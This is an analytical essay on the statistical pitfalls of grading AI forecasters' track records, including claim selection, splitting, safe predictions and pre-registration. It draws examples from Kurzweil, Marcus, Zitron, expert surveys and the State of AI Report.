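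He does dispute many of Arb's grades, such as the "unambiguously right" it gave to a statement that something "may well" happen and to an Asimov passage that is mostly questions about computers in professional sports. Other readers made similar complaints in comments on Karnofsky's post. Arb had marked Heinlein correct for predicting that a giant radar net and an electronic brain would control all aircraft. After a reader objected, Arb's data collector changed the grade to ambiguous, though the reader would have called it a miss. The same reader thought Arb had been too harsh on Heinlein's 1949 forecast of space travel in much less than fifty years, because Arb had taken it to mean mass travel. Arb keeps the exact wording and its reasons in a public spreadsheet and pays $5 for each cell it corrects, so these disputes can improve the data.

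Another commenter doubted that Karnofsky had avoided selection bias, because science fiction that imagines the future badly may look ridiculous a few decades later. In that case, only writers with reasonably good foresight would still be considered the Big Three.

Luu's grading is open to several objections. He counted every near miss as a miss, so an event that came a year late scored the same as one that never happened. He discarded "may" statements, which is sensible when calculating a hit rate but removes the forecasters' most cautious claims, so the remaining predictions can't show how overconfident they were in general. He also graded partly by whether a prediction had come true in spirit, marking the arrival of virtual artists by 2019 as a miss while allowing that it was "maybe arguably technically true". He left three of Kurzweil's predictions unchecked because the score was already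 so low.

None of these would bring Kurzweil's score anywhere near 86%. They matter more when someone compares Luu's 7% with Karnofsky's 44% as though the two percentages measured the same thing.

### Splitting and merging

In ordinary prose, somebody has to decide where each prediction ends. Karnofsky's appendix mentions an easier case, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which numbers its 100 technology forecasts. According to Open Philanthropy, a later reviewer could simply hand the list to eight experts for grading.

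Splitting a compound prediction into parts usually raises the score of a forecaster who says that things *will* happen. Suppose an optimist predicts that by 2027 AI agents will be able to do a company's bookkeeping, file its taxes and answer its auditors. Suppose also that each part independently has an 80% chance of coming true. The optimist will score 80% on average if the parts count as three predictions, but has only a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) of being right if they count as one, because all three parts must then come true.

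The effect reverses for predictions that something *won't* happen. A skeptic who predicts that agents won't be able to do all three jobs has a 49% chance of being right, because agents only have to fail at one of them. If the prediction is split into three separate "won't" claims, it scores 20% on average. Leaving compound claims whole therefore lowers the optimist's score by 29 points and raises the skeptic's by 29, so a scorecard that compares the two camps has to apply the same rule to both.

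The worst practice is to count a group of related statements as several predictions when they come true but as one when they fail, which is easy to do by accident. A commenter on Armstrong's results imagined four statements, the last three of which depend on the first. If the first comes true, a grader can count four successes. If it doesn't, the whole group looks like one mistake. If five of ten such groups come true, this counting gives 20 hits and 5 misses, so a forecaster who was right half the time scores 80%. Graders can avoid this bias by splitting the text into predictions before looking up any outcomes.

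Some sentences are hard to divide even then. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer graded the first statement false and the second true, then wondered why they were separate. Another reader replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each deserves a grade. A third argued that the second statement only clarifies the first and adds almost nothing new. The third reader has the better case. A workable test is whether anyone would have bothered to make the second claim alone, and in 1999 hardly anybody was predicting that local roads would stay conventional.

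Software doesn't yet settle such questions. In early 2025, Spicer asked two OpenAI models to extract the technology predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov for *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*. GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 on different runs, and the newer o1 found between 12 and 17. Arb's human readers had found 14. In a representative run, 10 predictions matched Arb's, and 7 of those received the same grade. Spicer suspected that the model had missed two of Arb's other predictions because it grouped statements about space that Arb had kept apart. Current models are much stronger, but they will still have to choose what counts as one prediction if their instructions don't define it.

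The opposite problem is that several entries can express one belief. All five of the 2019 statements that Armstrong's volunteers unanimously graded false concern virtual reality or lifelike projection, so splitting the text into statements counted Kurzweil's overestimate of one technology as at least five errors. The Wikipedia list includes his forecasts of self-driving cars or automated roads once for the early 2000s, once for 2009 and twice for 2019.

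If two statements make the same claim about the same date, a compiler should merge them. Forecasts with different dates should stay separate, because a reader who relied on the second could be misled again, and keeping only the last version would let a forecaster erase old mistakes by pushing back the date. A compiler can keep each dated version, label the versions as a group, and report the score with and without merging. In Luu's list, merging the four driving predictions into a single miss leaves 4 right out of 56, which is still 7%.

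### Claims that are nearly certain or say nothing

A forecaster can raise a hit rate by adding safe predictions. Someone with 10 hits out of 40 who adds 20 near-certainties that all come true will have 30 out of 60, which doubles the score from 25% to 50%. Armstrong's rules did not prevent this. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructs volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement is, and gives the prediction that people will breathe oxygen as an example of a true one.

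Armstrong's reason for the rule was that predictions often look more obvious afterward than they did at the time. His volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating for 2019 to the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue. He defended it as a real prediction because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes. But his method also produced entries with almost no predictive content. One said that scientists now fully recognize that the brain has many specialized regions, which they had known long before 1999. More volunteers chose "cannot decide" for that statement than for any other.

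Arb graded difficulty separately, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. Karnofsky could then report the difficult predictions, those rated 4 or 5, on their own. The three authors' combined hit rate was 44% overall and 40% on difficult predictions, but Heinlein's fell much further, from 19 of 60 to 1 of 17. His successes included predicting that there would be no time travel. Luu noticed the same pattern in Kurzweil, whose few hits tended to be dull ones, such as continued economic growth.

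Difficulty ratings are weak because the graders already know what happened. Forecasts that other people published in the same year would be a better guide to difficulty. A claim was safe if nearly everyone who mentioned its subject agreed with it. A compiler who can't find such forecasts can keep the safe claims in the sample and report them in a separate row, so that readers can see how much they contribute to the score.

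An empty claim such as "AI may transform accounting" is compatible with any outcome, so it doesn't belong in a hit rate. The compiler should still report how many such claims there were, because a writer with 10 firm predictions and 90 "may" statements has a different record from one with only 10 firm predictions.

### Counting claims or people

Even when claims are divided properly, a total score can mostly reflect the record of whoever made the most predictions. Suppose ten people predict what AI agents will be able to do. Nine of them make 4 predictions each and get 3 right. The tenth writes a newsletter, makes 64 predictions and gets 16 right.

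| | Predictions | Right | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine occasional forecasters | 36 | 27 | 75% |
| One newsletter writer | 64 | 16 | 25% |
| All predictions counted equally | 100 | 43 | 43% |
| All people counted equally | – | – | 70% |

Both of the last two rows are correct, but they measure different things. Of the published predictions, 43% came true, while the average forecaster's accuracy was 70%, because nine people scored 75% and one scored 25%. A headline saying that "forecasters were wrong more often than right" would fit the 43% figure but mislead almost every reader about nine of the ten forecasters.

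Clarke made 277 of the 389 graded predictions in Karnofsky's data, or 71%, so his accuracy largely determines the combined score. Counting the three authors equally lowers that score only from 44% to 41%, because Clarke happened to be about as accurate as Asimov, which nobody could have known before grading his predictions.

Counting people equally also has a drawback. Someone who made one prediction scores either 0% or 100% and has as much influence as someone who made 64, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses can move the average a long way. A compiler can reduce this effect by requiring a minimum number of predictions per person, though that excludes people who rarely make forecasts. Another option is to draw the same number of predictions at random from each prolific forecaster, which also reduces the grading. Reviews of a single person, such as Luu's 2026 review of the AI critic Ed Zitron,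 avoid the weighting problem, but a repeated claim can still dominate them.

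## How have the records of prominent AI skeptics been sampled?

In 2026, David Goldblatt and Dan Luu each graded the record of a well-known AI skeptic, and they came to opposite conclusions. Goldblatt had AI models grade claims from every newsletter post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has publicly criticized neural networks since 1992, and found him right more often than wrong. Luu, who had earlier reviewed the futurists, graded a selection of predictions by Ed Zitron, who owns a public relations firm and argues in his newsletter that AI is a bubble, and found him wrong about nearly everything. Zitron may be the worse forecaster, but the scoring also differed. Luu scored only predictions that had resolved, while Goldblatt also counted remarks about AI systems at the time, which are much easier to get right.

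### Every post by Gary Marcus

In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Goldblatt (davegoldblatt on GitHub) covers all 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. The project extracted 2,218 testable claims from them and graded each against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Because it included every post, the sample didn't depend on which ones people remembered.

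Working from the posts also avoids grading Marcus on other people's versions of his views. The journalist Casey Newton wrote that he had come to associate Marcus with the view that large language models (LLMs) were a folly that would soon go the way of NFTs. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that he has always expected human-level AI to arrive, just not soon, and that he expects LLMs to survive as one tool among many.

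Goldblatt explained his method in a Hacker News thread that frontpage has copied. He used two separate pipelines, one in which Anthropic's Claude graded the 2,218 claims by its own judgment and another in which OpenAI's ChatGPT compared 164 themes with documents published by AI companies. The project's term for combining them is "hybrid reconciliation", but Goldblatt described the ChatGPT pipeline as a conservative cross-check and said that the figures in his essay came from Claude's. He said the two models agreed on the clearest groups, such as claims about security flaws, and differed on edge cases.

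No human checked Claude's verdicts, and Claude stored them without its reasons or sources, so a reader can't tell why a claim passed. One commenter pointed to a February 2023 claim that Claude had marked "supported", which said that Tesla's product names mislead customers and could cause deaths. Goldblatt replied that evidence for it existed, including investigations by the US road safety regulator, but conceded that the dataset showed none of it. He accepted that the result was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

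Goldblatt still thought the pattern across topics was informative. Claude marked 57% of the 120 claims about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as supported, or about 68 claims. It marked 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted, or about 26. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a claim that wasn't contradicted may still be open. According to Goldblatt, Marcus did best on specific technical faults and worst on the claim that deep learning is "hitting a wall", which he repeated more often as the evidence against it grew.

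The overall verdict of "more right than wrong" is less informative because it depends on how many easy claims Marcus made. Another commenter found many of the supported claims vague or obvious, including a complaint that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Such claims raise his score just as safe predictions can raise a forecaster's hit rate.

Several critics in the thread also objected that Marcus uses small, correct claims to support large, doubtful ones. Grading each claim separately gives him several hits for the premises and at most one miss for the conclusion. One commenter suggested linking the claims into chains and marking down true claims that support a false one. That would confuse whether a claim is true with whether it supports the conclusion, since a chatbot's error is real whatever somebody infers from it. Reporting the forecasts in a separate row would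 address most of the objection without changing the grades.

Goldblatt invited readers to tell him about any wrong grades. Their corrections would improve individual entries but would be a poor way to estimate the error rate, because people mostly check verdicts they already dislike. If Marcus's critics are more active than his admirers, the corrections will lower his score even if Claude erred equally in both directions. Checking a random sample of 100 claims by hand would give a better estimate. If 15 of those grades were wrong, the error rate for the whole dataset would probably be between 9% and 23%.

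### What the posts and the extractor leave out

The sampling frame is Marcus's Substack, so it leaves out his six books, his Senate testimony, his talks and interviews, his social media posts and everything he said before May 2022. People often speak more loosely in a short post or a live interview than in an essay. If Marcus does too, which the essays alone can't show, the dataset makes him look more careful than he is.

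The software also had to choose which claims to keep from each post. It kept 4.7 on average, fewer than an essay usually makes. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) studied this step for fact-checking, where researchers break an AI model's long answers into simple claims. They point out that inaccurate or incomplete claims compromise the fact-check's results, and that the field lacked a standard way to compare extraction methods.

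Using a model to extract claims can bring back the selection bias that taking every post was meant to remove. By March 2026, a model's training data could already include the outcomes of many arguments made from 2022 to 2025. A vague sentence looks more testable once an event has confirmed or refuted it, so a model asked for testable claims may select such sentences more often than similar ones that remain unresolved. If it also picks out famous failures more easily than quiet successes, claims will have unequal chances of being included, as they do when an editor works from memory. People could test for this by marking every claim in 20 randomly chosen posts, without looking up any outcomes, and then checking which ones the model missed.

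The grades also date from a single day. The front page of his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, has a post from November 5, 2026 saying that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped", and another from the next day with five predictions about what would follow a $2.5 trillion fall in the markets. Those predictions came too late for the dataset. The fall could change some of the 63 grades on bubble claims, though a crash wouldn't show that an undated warning had been well timed.

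Even a complete record can get a flattering grade if the categories are badly chosen. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* covers ten years of statements by the writer Daniel Miessler. The first version sorted them into ten categories, and readers noticed that seven of these were for different ways of being right. The revised version has five categories, including one for open predictions, which receive no credit.

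### Luu's sample of Ed Zitron's predictions

Luu chose Zitron for his prominence, calling him the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu has seen (*Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*). According to a magazine profile quoted in Tsai's *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions* (2026), Zitron has more than 80,000 newsletter subscribers, his podcast reached Spotify's top 20 for technology, and he is a go-to source for doubts about AI.

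Luu started after seeing a screenshot of a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record. He couldn't tell how the poster had chosen the predictions. The post was on r/accelerate, a forum for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress, and the poster seemed to be one of them. At least one entry was wrong. According to the list, Zitron had predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but he had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised a lot more money.

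For his review of futurists, Luu read whole books and generally stopped only when an author became repetitive. He thought Zitron was so repetitive that this rule would have ended the review after a few predictions. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for correct or incorrect ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He thought ChatGPT had misread some of the posts, generally in ways that would have made the prediction count as a failure.

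That pattern suggests that a neutral request doesn't guarantee a neutral list. Zitron's critics have quoted his failed predictions widely, and ChatGPT may find those more easily than a success that nobody mentioned. By reading the linked posts, Luu could catch predictions that ChatGPT had misread, but he couldn't find correct predictions that it had never listed. Drawing Zitron's newsletters at random and reading each in full would have avoided this problem, but it would have taken many more hours.

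The failures he found are clear. Zitron thought that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He said the AI bubble would pop no later than the second quarter of 2026. He called Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. In a November 2024 talk he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025.

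Luu left out predictions that were still open, impossible to refute, or nearly certain to come true. He also left out false statements about the past or present, such as Zitron's claim in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. These rules are sensible for a scorecard of predictions, but they make his verdict on Zitron impossible to compare with the one on Marcus. Applying Goldblatt's rules might not improve Zitron's record much, though. Luu guesses that most of Zitron's factual statements are wrong too, but notes that he hasn't sampled them at random.

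Excluding predictions that haven't resolved yet removes most of what Zitron has said recently. Heer (2026) notes in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* that the wrong predictions Luu documents run up to November 2025. By then, Zitron had written that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated statements afterward. Tsai quotes a defender who thinks Zitron is right that OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to earn enough to pay for their commitments, and that building too many data centers could cause an economic crisis. Neither claim can be graded yet, so Zitron's score largely omits the arguments his readers find most persuasive.

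Luu's treatment of the OpenAI prediction is harder to judge. The Reddit list counted the prediction as a miss, although it was literally correct. Luu left it out, arguing that OpenAI was almost certain to spend more than it earned, and that a company in that position must either raise money or fail. He illustrates the problem with the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 99.9% receives almost no penalty if the event happens and a penalty of about 0.998 if it doesn't.

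Someone who gets ten such forecasts wrong has an average penalty of 0.998. If they add 90 near-certainties that all come true, the average falls to 0.10, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Luu is therefore right that safe predictions can outweigh the informative ones. But a rule against safe predictions mostly removes correct ones, and he applied it when he already knew the outcomes. Listing the OpenAI prediction in a separate row would have been better, because readers could then decide for themselves whether to count it.

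Luu expects his post to contain several errors, because he gets sloppy when reading a long run of bad arguments. After a reader wrote to him, he changed one entry because he had read it as being about GPT-5 when it was probably about GPT-4.5. He thinks grading well would take either a reader with unusual endurance or a team whose members grade independently.

Luu's sample is still good enough to show that Zitron is overconfident. Suppose Luu missed many correct predictions, and Zitron actually made 200 forecasts with 99.9% confidence. If that confidence were justified, only 0.2 of them would fail on average, and if the forecasts were unrelated, the chance of three or more failures would be about one in a thousand. A handful of failures is therefore evidence of overconfidence however many successes are missing. Forecasts about the same industry do tend to fail together, which weakens the calculation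 somewhat, and the probabilities are Luu's reading of Zitron's language, since Zitron didn't state any. The missing successes would matter more for a hit rate, because each one would raise it.

Zitron has said little about his failed predictions. According to Heer, when Vanity Fair asked about the ones since 2024, Zitron said he had learned a lot in those two years.

### Other collections of Zitron's failures

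Other critics chose Zitron's statements by hand. On Hacker News, simianwords posted a list of his predictions so that readers could judge his track record, but included only ones that seemed to have failed. One entry is a claim about past traffic rather than a prediction. Zitron had cited figures showing that ChatGPT's traffic in January 2024 was 11% below its peak, and simianwords counted this against him because the number of users later grew ninefold, although that growth doesn't contradict the earlier drop.

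His defenders disputed other grades. Zitron had written that AI video wouldn't get "truly fixed" just by waiting a year, and the list counts the improvement in video since 2024 as a refutation. One defender replied that by "fixed" Zitron meant a viable business that justified its cost. That reading is generous, since the sentence was about video quality, but the wording is loose enough to allow it.

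The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* is more careful. It draws on a reading of several hundred thousand words of Zitron's recent work and compares his article of March 18, 2024 with one of April 21, 2026. In the first, Zitron quoted companies that said AI had no effect on their revenue. By the second, far more companies were paying for AI, and he relied much more on accusations that the AI companies were lying about their income. The comparison is good evidence that his argument changed while his conclusion stayed the same, but it was not designed to measure how often he was right.

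### Problems chosen because a model failed them

Skeptics also make lists, usually of questions that the latest model gets wrong. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, failing at causal, physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. The blogger Scott Alexander later used Marcus's lists to argue that such flaws don't last. A wiki page titled *Gary Marcus* quotes Alexander as saying that most of the flaws "got fixed quickly in future updates".

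Both uses of these lists have a statistical problem. Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so a model may fail a question today that it would usually pass. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of passing each of 100 questions. On average it fails 30, and a skeptic publishes those 30 with a score of zero. If somebody reruns the same model on that list, it will pass about 21 of the 30 without having improved. The skeptic's list makes the model look much worse than it is, and an enthusiast's rerun then makes the model seem to have improved rapidly.

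Rerunning the other 70 questions would reveal the mistake, because the model would fail about 21 of them and its overall score would still be about 70 out of 100. But nobody reruns them because they were never published.

How large the effect is depends on how consistent the model is. If question $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of passing on each run, the expected number that fail the first time and pass the second is

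$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

The table shows three models that would each pass 70 of the 100 questions on average.

| How the model's chances are spread | Failures on first run | Passes when those failures are rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 30 | 21 |
| 60 questions always passed, 20 passed half the time, 20 never passed | 30 | 5 |
| 70 questions always passed, 30 never passed | 30 | 0 |

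A list of a model's failures doesn't necessarily contain many that happened by chance. A compiler can check by running each question several times before publishing the list. Someone who wants to measure progress should give the list to the old model again as well as to the new one. If the old model now passes 21 of 30 questions and the new one passes 27, the improvement is 6 questions, not 27.

Selection can also bias comparisons with people. Alexander gave a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT, and she scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He took the close result as a sign that GPT-3's weakness was one of degree. If Marcus had kept some of the questions because a version of GPT had missed them, the test favored the child, since no questions had been chosen because she found them hard. GPT-3 might have matched her on a neutral set. Marcus wrote a reply, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open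 Thread 228* records that he was unhappy to be described as thinking that GPT's performance "proves" something about the whole approach.

In his reply to Newton, Marcus agreed that models now pass his examples. His main answer was that the published questions were presumably in the models' training data by then, and that passing them is different from overcoming the general class of error. He maintained that none of the areas of weakness he and Davis had identified in 2020 had been "remotely robustly solved".

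Marcus is right that success on published examples is weak evidence. If a model has already seen a question about stacking objects and its answer, a correct response shows little about whether it can handle stacking other objects. Researchers can test this by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping all of them, whatever the results. If a model passes 27 of the 30 original questions but only 15 of 30 new ones, the results support Marcus's explanation. If it passes 27 of each, the weakness has mostly gone.

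But nobody can grade his claim about classes of error without first setting a pass mark. "Robustly solved" could mean correct answers to 90% of new questions or to every question anybody can think of, and on the second reading a single error would always be enough to uphold the claim. His statement was also about the models of its time, and Luu, writing in 2026, calls the progress in mathematics and the sciences since then very rapid.

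Marcus has also set some tests in advance. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) refers back to ten challenges he raised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. Some are within reach of ordinary people, while others would take exceptional ability. A list like this can still favor tasks that are hard for models, but a task doesn't get onto it just because a model gave one unlucky answer.

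### From two skeptics to skeptics in general

The records of Marcus and Zitron are weak evidence about AI skeptics in general, because reviewers picked these two for being famous and prolific, and writers often become famous by being more extreme than their colleagues. Luu quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski, who argues that writers gain a large following by taking crisp positions that leave no room for doubt, and that the attention then pushes them further. Luu recommends a more careful critic of AI, who writes as whitequark and has a much smaller audience than Zitron. Tetlock found the same tendency among political experts, the most sought-after of whom were less accurate.

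Marcus complained that Newton had treated him as a stand-in for all AI skepticism, and he named 15 other skeptics Newton hadn't mentioned, including Zitron, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Many of them write about discrimination, safety or how models work rather than about when a bubble will burst, so their records could be very different from Zitron's even if they share his low opinion of the industry.

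For a conclusion about skeptics, the sample size is two: Marcus and Zitron. The 2,218 claims don't increase it, because they all come from one person. Even if somebody had drawn the two at random, and everyone agreed that one had a good record and the other a bad one, the 95% interval for the share of skeptics with good records would run from about 1% to 99%.

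## What does fixing the claims in advance correct, and what does it leave?

The people who reviewed Marcus's and Zitron's claims chose which ones to grade after many had already come true or failed. With pre-registration, someone publishes the claims and the grading rules before the outcomes are known, so nobody can add or drop a claim because of how it turned out. If the compiler then grades the whole list, true and false claims are equally likely to count, and the hit rate for that list has no selection bias.

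A scorecard whose claims were fixed in advance may still be a poor guide to predictions that aren't on its list. Its author chooses which claims to register without seeing the outcomes, but some ways of choosing still favor claims that will come true.

### What to freeze

Suppose someone wants to register the claim that AI agents won't be able to prepare a company's accounts by the end of 2027. They need to fix five things before the outcome is known.

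1. The full list of claims. If the author publishes 20, all 20 count. Writing several lists and later revealing the best one brings back the original bias.
2. The exact wording, including the size of the company and how much help the agent may have. This prevents later retellings from sharpening the claim, as they did with Dreyfus's remark about chess.
3. The deadline, with a promise not to grade any claim before it. Otherwise the failures come in first.
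4. The grading rule: what evidence counts, how to treat a near miss, and what to do if the thing being measured disappears.
5. The grader. An author who picks a judge afterward can pick a friendly one.

The grading rule matters most when an event nearly fits a prediction. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute left the question open because it was about initial release, and Anthropic had already released both models. Someone writing the rule just after the suspension could have argued for either verdict.

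### Sixty-nine forecasts graded by their authors

The State of AI Report has registered forecasts every year since 2018, and 33 of the 69 graded so far were full hits. With half credit for partial hits, yearly scores range from 44% to 75%, but each year had only six to ten forecasts, so luck could easily explain the differences. Through the 2024 edition, forecasts about what companies would build and sell scored 75%. The four forecasts about geopolitics scored 38%, as did the four about investment.

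The State of AI Report publishes the wording of every forecast and the reason for every verdict, so anyone can check how well the claims stayed fixed. The report says it never edits a forecast after publication. But according to the notes in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), it broadened one 2023 forecast a year later. The forecast originally predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The report changed this to "acquires or builds" and graded the forecast a hit.

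Two other hits look generous under the report's own definition, which counts a forecast as a partial hit when events approach a threshold without crossing it. One forecast was that a leading language model would train on ten times as much data as an earlier model called Chinchilla. The model cited reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), about nine times Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. The other was that a small image-recognition model would match the record accuracy with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited fell 1.35 points short of the record and used about a fifth of the parameters. Moving all three hits to partial hits lowers the strict hit rate from 48% to 43%. The drop matters, but it is much smaller than the 47-point error that relying on an editor's memory could introduce in the opening example of 200 claims.

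The record also helps to show how much safe predictions affect the hit rate. By a rough count, five of the 69 forecasts were that something would not happen or would stay the same, such as that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Four of the five were hits and one was partial. Of the other 64, 29 (45%) were hits.

Registering a vague claim doesn't make it clearer. The full text of one of the nine forecasts still open is "AGI 2027." Nobody can grade it until someone defines AGI, and by then the person choosing the definition may know how it will affect the verdict.

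### A fixed sentence with a moving definition

For most events on his 2018 list, Rodney Brooks gave a year before which they would not happen ("no earlier than"), a year by which they would happen, or both. He says he has not changed the text of the predictions since he published them.

Brooks has changed how he reads his predictions. In January 2025 he added a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for achievements that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but rely on human help. His main example is Waymo's taxis, because remote staff can give them instructions. When he graded one forecast early, about driverless taxis in 50 cities, he relaxed the definition to count services like Waymo's. This made the forecast easier to refute, but he still judged it right.

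But his list also includes a prediction, still open, that no driverless taxi service in a major US city will offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. The prediction still stands under the strict definition, but Waymo appears to have refuted it already under the relaxed one. Although the wording has been public for almost nine years, the verdict depends on a definition he was still adjusting in August 2026.

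Brooks also says that at the end of 2017 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing it. That was sensible and probably spared him a wrong prediction. But it means his record covers only subjects he felt able to judge, so it is a poor guide to how he would do on questions someone else picked.

### Registering other people's claims

A third party can register claims by people who would never score their own predictions. But the third party has to work with the speakers' original wording and decide whose claims to register.

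Each year, in *2025 in AI predictions* and its predecessors, Taylor has collected forecasts that others posted on various dates and graded the ones that have come due. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and prefers specific claims about the near future. Of the 12 graded predictions about 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI, while the tenth, Taylor's own, underestimated it. The fully correct prediction was a negative claim by Gary Marcus, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set with Miles Brundage.

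Taylor points out that the result is probably lopsided because people who make notable predictions about next year are more likely to believe that it will be impressive. Registering their claims early prevents hindsight bias, but it can't add the forecasts of people who expected an ordinary year and saw no reason to post about it.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers only 11 forecasts, which it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 4, 2026, five had settled, and one of those had come true. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which had a target date of 2021, so whoever added it almost certainly knew it had failed. A public ledger with fixed criteria can still become a collection of famous failures if forecasts are added after their outcomes are known.

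### Asking everyone the same questions

Surveys avoid the problem of who volunteers a prediction by asking everyone a fixed set of questions, as Tetlock did with his political experts. In one such survey, run by the group AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Five of the 11 questions asked for the best score on a benchmark.

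| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given to respondents at first | Median forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
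| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of a strong human solution.)

The median forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, seven points too high on a third, and too low on OSWorld by 13 points and Cybench by 20. Part of the Cybench miss came from a mistake in the question, which fixing the question in advance does not correct. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that the organizers told respondents the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error.

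Other answers were further off. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but about 0.6% did.

One of the 11 questions was never resolved. Respondents had given a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category. Losing one question does little harm if the reason is unrelated to the outcome. But if companies stopped publishing measurements whenever the results looked alarming, the remaining questions would make AI seem less capable or less dangerous than it was. Several respondents had expected companies to do this with Cybench.

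Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Somewhat reassuringly, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected such machines after 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them earlier. But both groups were enthusiasts, and hardly anyone in the comparison thought such machines were 50 years away.

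### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has a broader membership. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey in which AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) answer the same questions.

Some of the panel's forecasts became outdated quickly. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast time horizons as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model with a three-hour time horizon at 80% succeeds four times in five on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The longest time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

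The newest published round, from May and June, is mostly about long-term risks, so little of it can be graded yet. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. One question asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025), the institute reported the answers as the probability of each outcome. Someone certain that the panel would split evenly between "slow" and "moderate" would have answered 50% for each, and readers would have mistaken this for doubt about which would happen. The institute revised its report after the complaint. An outsider could find the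 error because the exact question was public.

### Todd's review

The writer Benjamin Todd used LEAP's questions to compare groups in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He first checks the projections in an article he published in March 2025, because many readers had accused it of repeating company hype. He then checks the forecasts he registered when he joined the panel in August 2025. He compares these with the forecasts of the panel's other members, a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the AI 2027 scenario and statements by company leaders.

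| Question | What others expected | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Lower than Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
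| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Apparently in September 2026 |

He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. By his account, anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

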